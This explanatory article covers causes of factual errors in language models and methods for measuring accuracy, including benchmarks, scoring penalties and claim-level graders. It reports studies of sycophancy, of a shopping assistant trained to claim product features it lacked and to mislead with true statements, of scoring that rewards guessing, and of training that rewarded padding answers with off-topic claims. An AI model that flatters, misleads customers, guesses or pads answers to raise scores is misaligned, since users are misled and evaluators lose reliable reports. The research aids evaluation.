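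Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a model that fits its task poorly. A trigram model, an older technique that predicts each word from the previous two, shows how such a limit can force errors. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on. Counts, sums and other results that follow from a rule deserve suspicion when the system produced them without running a program.

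### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Training text contains errors, and repetition helps a model learn myths as well as facts such as birthdays. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, replied that coughing can help. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they were better at predicting what people write, including popular errors.

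That finding applies to models with little or no later training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so there is no longer good reason to expect a bigger chatbot to repeat more myths. High scores on TruthfulQA have also become weaker evidence of truthfulness, because its questions have been public for five years and newer models may have been trained on them.

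Models may still repeat misconceptions that were too obscure for anyone to correct, such as an error that one textbook copied from another. Asking the same question again is a poor check for these errors. It exposed DeepSeek-V3's unreliability about a birthday, because the model gave three different dates, but a model that has learned a myth can repeat it every time. Asking several models may not help either. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a warning that polling models for agreement does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions they share.

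### Answers that people like

Training a model on people's preferences can add errors as well as remove them. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the human preference data they examined, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

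*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states something false and a model drafts many answers. If answers that agree with the user are more common among the highly rated drafts than among all the drafts, training towards high ratings makes the model more likely to agree.

It is less clear how often ratings have this bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and agreement often helped most when the user deserved it. So training on these ratings does not encourage flattery in every case, though it can in particular subjects or under particular instructions to raters. Still, flattering models can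 reach the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied persuasion in a simulated shop. A customer who could see only the prices asked an assistant for a product with some feature, such as 5G. They controlled the information the assistant had about that feature in the cheapest product, then compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

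| What the assistant's data said | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so before training the data supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature. After training, the data supported only 39% of these claims, while more than 80% of the assistant's answers now received the top satisfaction rating.

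Liang and colleagues also compared the assistant's claims with the probability the model assigned to each statement. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is 0 when claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. They interpret this to mean that the model's claims had largely stopped reflecting its probabilities, though the probabilities had not become much less accurate.

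Training also increased paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than any other kind of misleading language in the study. An evaluator who checks such an answer claim by claim will find nothing false in it. But human judges agreed only weakly about what counts as paltering, and the models were small and old. The training also rewarded satisfaction before customers knew what they had bought. Training on ratings given after delivery might well have discouraged the false claims.

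### Facts that have changed

A model's training text ends on some date, and what the model learned stays the same until developers train it again. This is the simplest explanation for why DeepSeek said in September 2026 that Keir Starmer was still prime minister. But a later end date would not fully solve the problem, because training text that ended in August 2026 would contain two years of news articles that call Starmer the prime minister and only a few weeks of articles that call Burnham that.

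Outdated claims can be hard to catch because they used to be true. A reader who checks one may find dozens of reputable pages that support it, all written before the facts changed. Any claim about current facts is at risk of being outdated, including claims about prices, laws, officeholders, records and medical guidelines.

### Errors in the question or the retrieved page

A model also uses whatever text it receives along with the question, and that text may be wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which factual questions were accompanied by a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. Models moved towards the wrong answer whether the sentence came from the user or from another source, and they moved further when the text described that other source as more accurate. Giving more weight to accurate sources is sensible, but a model often has no evidence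 of a source's accuracy beyond the text itself, and anyone can label a web page official. The experiment placed the false statement in the question, not in a search result, but retrieved pages could plausibly mislead a model in the same way, whether their errors are honest or deliberate.

Users can easily supply a false premise by accident. A user who asks why 12,210 people crossed the Channel in the first half of 2026, when that number is wrong, may get a good explanation about weather and boats that doesn't correct it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* mentions a study in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Long conversations add to the risk. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), several studies found that models often accept a user's wrong correction and compound the error in later replies, so an evaluator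 who reads only the last answer can miss where it went wrong. Users are sometimes right, so whether a changed answer is a bad sign depends on whether the user offered evidence or only objected.

| Cause | Claims most at risk | Check that would catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fact rare or absent in the training text | Exact dates, titles, figures and quotations about little-known people or works | Find a record of that particular fact |
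| Task that the model handles badly | Counts, sums and other results that follow from a rule | Redo the working with a calculator or a program |
| Falsehood copied from the training text | Folk wisdom and errors that many texts repeat | Find research that tested the belief; don't poll other chatbots |
| Training on human approval | Praise, agreement with the user, recommendations | Ask again without stating an opinion, and look for drawbacks that the answer left out |
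| Fact that has changed | Officeholders, prices, laws, guidelines | Find a source from the right date |
| Error in the question or a retrieved page | Anything that rests on the user's premise or on a single page | Check the premise separately, and trace the page's claim to its origin |

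## How is accuracy measured when the right answer is known?

The simplest way to measure a model's factual accuracy is to ask it many questions with known answers and count how often it is right. A typical question is when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (24 June 1896). Test builders choose questions with one stable answer and write down a reference answer for each. The model answers without searching the web, and a grader compares each reply with the reference answer.

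### Writing the questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The question writers had to make each question specific enough to have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could be answered with Chicago or with the name of a law firm, so the question had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Each answer needed a supporting web page and had to be available by the end of 2023.

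SimpleQA's question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. The test is therefore hard by design, and a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of ordinary questions wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later test, FACTS Parametric, which starts from questions that have interested many users and requires every answer to be supported by Wikipedia. Like SimpleQA, it keeps only questions that are difficult for models.

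For SimpleQA, a second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two disagreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15 and the third person had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, so Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty. One question was faulty because two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

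### Errors in the reference answers

In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research found more problems in SimpleQA and reduced it to 1,000 questions.

| What Haas and colleagues did | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Started with SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Kept one question for each source page | 3,095 |
| Removed near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Removed questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
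| Balanced the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Removed questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Removed questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 |

The near-duplicates came from a set that included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that happened to be accurate on Colombian local history would have gained almost three percentage points from those questions.

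Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because their answers were ambiguous or conflicting. That share is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the difference probably comes from how Haas and colleagues chose questions in the earlier steps. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. If a question's reference answer is wrong, correct responses are marked as incorrect, so selecting for difficulty tends to increase the share of faulty questions.

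Tests written by specialists have errors too. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, which addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Wrong reference answers matter most when scores are high. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly can score at most 97%, and a model can score 100% only by giving the same wrong answers as the test.

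### How a grader marks a reply

The grader in SimpleQA marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a question asks for a footballer, a reply that names the right one and a wrong one is incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty about the second name. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader about two.

To find replies that were harder to grade, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random, and read the replies on which its verdicts varied most. Some of these gave approximate numbers. For example, when asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour, a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, but the reference answer was 200. Other replies said that the information didn't exist, or listed several candidates without choosing one. Under the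 revised instructions, a reply that never settles on one candidate counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses.

They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. A range keeps the grader from marking harmless rounding as wrong, but it can let false claims through. The accepted answers to a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 range from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. With a 5% margin, Gemini's false figure of 12,210 Channel arrivals would also pass, because the official figure is 11,884.

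Even careful instructions to a grader can conflict. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade, partly correct, for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. The grading instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but count "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million, on the grounds that it gives more detail than necessary.

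### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's accuracy but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA with two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

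Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" might score lower (3 or 4 points out of 10) than an otherwise fair answer containing a hallucination (5 or 6). Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the scores can affect how much the released model guesses.

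SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified try to discourage guessing with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts. One more attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 56% therefore gains, on average, from a guess that has a 30% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues recognised that the F-score can still reward guessing and suggested subtracting points for wrong answers.

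The table shows three models' results on SimpleQA Verified with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |

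GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy and on the F-score, but its net score is much lower because almost two-thirds of its replies were wrong.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the penalty. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

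*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer when *p* is above the threshold

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The right penalty depends on the question. Someone trying to remember a film's name may welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right, but a parent asking about a child's dose of medicine would not.

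### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

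The test instructs each model to give just the answer and adds that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. If *c* replies are correct, *q* are partly correct, *w* are wrong and *a* are abstentions, the three main measures are:

- **Accuracy** = *c*/(*c* + *q* + *w* + *a*)
- **Net score** = 100 × (*c* − *w*)/(*c* + *q* + *w* + *a*), which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index
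- **Hallucination rate** = *w*/(*q* + *w* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is a share of the non-correct replies, not of all replies.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (copy of 1 November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Out of every 100 replies, 68 were correct, about 68 − 46 = 22 were wrong, and the remaining 10 were abstentions or partly correct. Wrong answers made up about 22 of the 32 replies that were not fully correct, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model in the launch results, had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it was correct on only 16% of the questions, so it also gave about 22 wrong answers in 100. The two models answered different sets of questions, but their results show that models with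 very different hallucination rates can give the same number of wrong answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1, at 4%. When it didn't give a correct answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partly correct one. Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, which suggests that its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy would then be 48% or less. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model answers many questions correctly, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

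Launch scores were much lower than recent ones. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only two of the other 35 models scored above zero, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis says this lowered most models' scores, so the change in questions can't explain the improvement.

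The penalty for wrong answers partly determines which model comes first. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would beat it 68 to 59. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, partly because a model that refused every question would have come fourth at launch. At half a point, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon about 56. These calculations assume that both models would give the same answers under any penalty, but telling a model the penalty might well change its answers.

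No model led in every subject at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 was best in business; and Grok 4 was best in health and science. Someone choosing a model for medical questions should look at the health score first, although it covers far more than children's doses.

### Telling the model the scoring rule

AA-Omniscience's published instructions to the model rank a wrong answer below an abstention but don't specify by how much. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question includes the scoring rule. They stated the rule as a reward for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. The best strategy is the same as with an error penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), because subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, −*L* and 0.

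A February 2026 experiment tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to find out whether scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. With the check, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average points per question without and with this check.

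| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

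Under ordinary scoring, with no penalty and no stated rule, the check lowered every model's score. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it, even though it reduced errors. When the questions stated the rule, the check raised every score, with or without a penalty. But when the stated rule had no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. Those small gains therefore come from having two attempts, and don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

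Stating the rule had an effect even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that errors carried no penalty, presumably because it guessed more often. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception.

However, the models did not abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero. The check improved scores at both penalties too.

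Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would matter to them, so a test that doesn't state its scoring rule is closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain at a stated threshold of 90% and still guess confidently when no threshold is given. Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained also leaves out replies such as "I would guess 1968, but check", which may be the most useful kind. The researchers also used default settings and did not train any models, so the experiment shows what different scoring rules would reward, but not how developers would respond. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI.

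### Leaked questions

Haas and colleagues report that models that can search the web answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. The test therefore measures what a model remembers, and is a poor measure of how accurately a chatbot answers when it can search. As with TruthfulQA, newer models may have been trained on SimpleQA's questions and answers, which have been public since 2024. This problem, which researchers call contamination, can make the test unreliable even as a measure of memory.

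Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. If models had learned the published questions, they should do better on those than on the private ones. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, scores on the two sets were almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average score 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence against widespread leakage of the public set. However, the average could still hide an advantage for one or two models, and the comparison would miss a leak that affected both sets equally.

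### Scores that developers report themselves

Many published scores come from the model's developer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copy listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra. A copy from about three hours later listed 2%, and by the next day the figure was back to 4.2%. The rate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back over the same period.

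In the announcement, OpenAI also changed the score of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, on part of FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Some other changes favoured Anthropic's models, including higher scores on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and how the test is run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. According to a footnote, the scores were the highest a model reached at any level of effort, so ordinary users may get worse results.

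Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's technical documentation did not even include the number of questions in the hallucination test. Readers need that number to interpret the change from 4.2% to 2%. On a test with 200 questions, the change would amount to about four different verdicts, which could easily be chance. On a test with 5,000 questions, it would amount to about 110, and a reader would want to know what OpenAI had changed.

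## How can a long answer and its citations be checked?

A chatbot's biography of a scientist or explanation of a disease may contain dozens of claims, too many for one short reference answer to cover. Evaluators usually split such an answer into its claims and check each against documents. A six-step procedure has become standard, and language models now do most of it.

1. Split the answer into claims.
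2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Drop anything that nobody could verify, such as an opinion.
4. Gather evidence for each remaining claim, usually with a web search.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

### Splitting the answer into claims

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and that he received the physics Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" gives two claims, but the second begins with "He", so searching for it would be useless. The paper's software replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. The repaired claim is slightly wrong, because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922. With the claims separated, an evaluator can accept the first and reject the second, but could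 easily miss the error because many pages mention Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize.

Splitting became common after *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a score of the same name and tested it on biographies. For a single answer, the score is

*f* = (claims that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The first assumption is doubtful in the Einstein example.

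Language models can accurately split simple text into individual claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the model missed only three claims. The study checked only whether the model extracted claims correctly, so a false claim could count as a success. The answers were also easy to split because they were biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements.

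Even so, a sentence can be split into claims faithfully in several ways. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) ran the scoring method VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The lists differ much more between methods. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gave one small model the splitting instructions from FActScore and then those from VeriScore. On one set of single sentences, the model produced an average of 10.8 claims per sentence with FActScore's instructions and 2.5 with VeriScore's.

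Splitting a sentence into more claims can make the final verdict less accurate. Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if the evidence supports every claim in it. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a true sentence has a 14% chance of failing when split into three claims and a 43% chance when split into eleven. In their experiment, the finer split did lead to less accurate verdicts on these sentences.

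Splitting a sentence can also lose one of its claims. "Crossings fell because the weather was bad" might become "crossings fell" and "the weather was bad", which can both be true even if the weather did not cause the fall. Magomere and colleagues therefore propose having the model list relationships such as cause, attribution and negation before it splits anything.

### Deciding what to check

Later methods extended this approach beyond biographies. SAFE, which a team led by Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, rewrites vague references, drops claims irrelevant to the question and searches Google for evidence. The developers of VeriScore, another 2024 method, objected that the relevance check also discarded many verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and it reads the neighbouring sentences as it does so, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

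Claimify, a claim-extraction method from Microsoft researchers in 2025, handles ambiguous sentences. In "The minister met the ambassador after he resigned", either man might have resigned. Claimify uses the surrounding text to determine which one did, and extracts no claim from the sentence if the text doesn't make it clear. Earlier methods might pick one reading and check a claim that wasn't in the original answer.

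These filters are still imperfect. Two of the researchers in Amatya and colleagues' study read 300 items that VeriScore had extracted and agreed that 24 were not claims. An answer that consists mostly of vague assertions can also earn a high score from its few concrete ones, because the filters drop the rest. Evaluators should therefore report how much of an answer they left unchecked.

### Gathering evidence

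A claim's verdict depends heavily on where the software looks for evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against web search results, then checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. This happened because Wikipedia lacked many facts found on the wider web, and VeriScore gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one.

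More search results don't necessarily help. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge sentences from long answers using the top ten results of one search per sentence. It caught 16% of the sentences that the evidence contradicted or left undecided. With twenty results, it caught 11%. Adding a second search aimed at the uncertain part of a sentence raised the figure to 52%, but the model also wrongly flagged more supported sentences, recognising 89% of them instead of 95%.

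ElementCheck runs these second searches only for complicated sentences. It first maps the links a sentence makes between entities, such as a person and a discovery. If the entities form one connected network in which no two are more than three links apart, the software judges the sentence whole instead of splitting it. Otherwise, it judges each link separately and searches again about those it can't decide. On this test set, SAFE averaged 94 searches per answer, VeriScore 34 and ElementCheck 21.

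On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from all the others. ElementCheck was better when they also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from undecided ones.

Evidence must also come from the right date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test from questions about misleading information on social media. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so the team recorded the date to which each verdict applies.

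### The undecided claims

In a study by Niwa and colleagues, three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from 170 answers by eleven models. Of the 1,738 claims they could evaluate, the evidence supported 929, contradicted 250 and left 559 undecided. The models were right 53% of the time if undecided claims count as failures, or 79% if those claims are excluded.

Neither percentage is clearly the right one, because an undecided claim may be an invention that no page mentions or a true detail that the search missed. The search found candidate pages for all but two of the 1,913 claims, so most undecided verdicts did not come from an empty search. The models included GPT-3.5 and others from 2023 and 2024, so neither percentage is a good guide to current chatbots. But the 26-point gap comes entirely from how undecided claims are counted, so a published score is hard to interpret without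 knowing which rule was used.

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by writing only what it is surest of, so SAFE and VeriScore also reward detail. If an answer has *T* claims, the evidence supports *S* of them, and the evaluator wants *K* supported facts, then

- **Precision** = *S*/*T*
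- **Recall** = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims (*T*), the evidence supports 8 of them (*S*), and the evaluator wanted 16 supported claims (*K*). Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the F1 formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), which here is 16/26. Adding a supported claim therefore raises the score until *S* reaches *K*, even if the claim is trivial.

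| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The same answer, with one true claim split into five | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The original answer plus 8 trivial truths | 18 | 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A single true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The second answer contains the same information as the first. The third might add that the scientist was a person, was born and had parents.

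The choice of *K* is largely arbitrary. With *K* = 8, the original answer would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Evaluators often set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that this could change F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

Training a model to raise such a score rewards it for exploiting these weaknesses. Amatya and colleagues retrained one small model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One method, FactGRPO, bases its reward mainly on *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. This gives 0.73 to an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 but 0.79 to one with 80 out of 100. The reward rose with the number of claims that were true but off topic, and 36% of the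 trained model's biographies contained such claims. Padding also appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every model in the study that wrote at length, not just the one trained with FactGRPO.

Another method, FAITH, had the opposite problem. Its model had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were only about one sentence long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, but its recall was 0.02. On a second set of prompts, many of its answers contained no claims to check. Its precision was 10% if the evaluator scored these answers as zero and 78% if it excluded them. None of the five methods clearly beat the original model overall, though a smaller training budget than in the original studies may have held some of them back.

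### Ten true claims that mislead

One remedy for padding is to count only relevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues did this for models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. The true drops are probably smaller, because the language model that filtered the claims was right about 99% of those it kept but only about 55% of those it removed.

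Claims also vary in how relevant they are to the question. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. An answer that says there is normally a fee is wrong about the one thing the user wanted to know, but an ordinary score counts that error no more than a wrong aside about the emergency number. In their data, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. An evaluator can score those claims separately, so that many correct asides don't hide a wrong answer.

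Omissions are harder to catch. An answer could make ten true claims about a medicine's discovery, its uses and the patients it helped, but leave out that it was withdrawn from the market for damaging the liver. Its precision would be 1.0. If the evaluator wanted ten facts, its recall would also be 1.0, because this kind of recall counts supported facts regardless of which ones they are. To catch the omission, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. VeriFact, a 2025 method, partly does this with a set of reference facts, but such a list takes work to write and reflects its writer's judgement about what matters.

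The order of claims can also mislead. "The company replaced its chief executive. Its profits doubled." suggests that the new executive deserves the credit, even if the profits doubled first. Both sentences can be true, so an evaluator who checks them separately will miss the false suggestion. The evaluator therefore also needs to read the whole answer and consider what a reader would conclude from it.

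### How well graders agree with people

In 2024, SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Its developers sided with SAFE in 76 of 100 disagreements they reviewed, so crowdworkers' mistakes explain some of the mismatch.

Recent graders do better, at least when they have the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether the quotations that models attach to clinical claims support those claims. Two people and a DeepSeek model each rated the claims in 70 claim-quotation pairs as fully supported, partly supported or neither. The model agreed with one person on 91% of the pairs and with the other on 89%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91%. Both people confirmed all 30 pairs that the model had rated fully supported. When the model and a person disagreed, the model was usually stricter.

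Other studies also find that acceptances are more reliable than rejections. In the audit of 300 claims by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims, though the annotators had agreed with each other on only 78% before they settled their differences. On claims where they had agreed from the start, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections were correct. If it accepted 60 claims out of 100 and these rates held, about 58 of the accepted claims and 14 of the rejected ones would be supported, so the true precision would be about 72%, not 60%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. It missed only one of the 46 claims that another annotator had found unsupported.

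Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade the same material. The two models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences, which are harder to grade than single claims because a sentence can be partly true. Even high agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since both models can make the same mistake.

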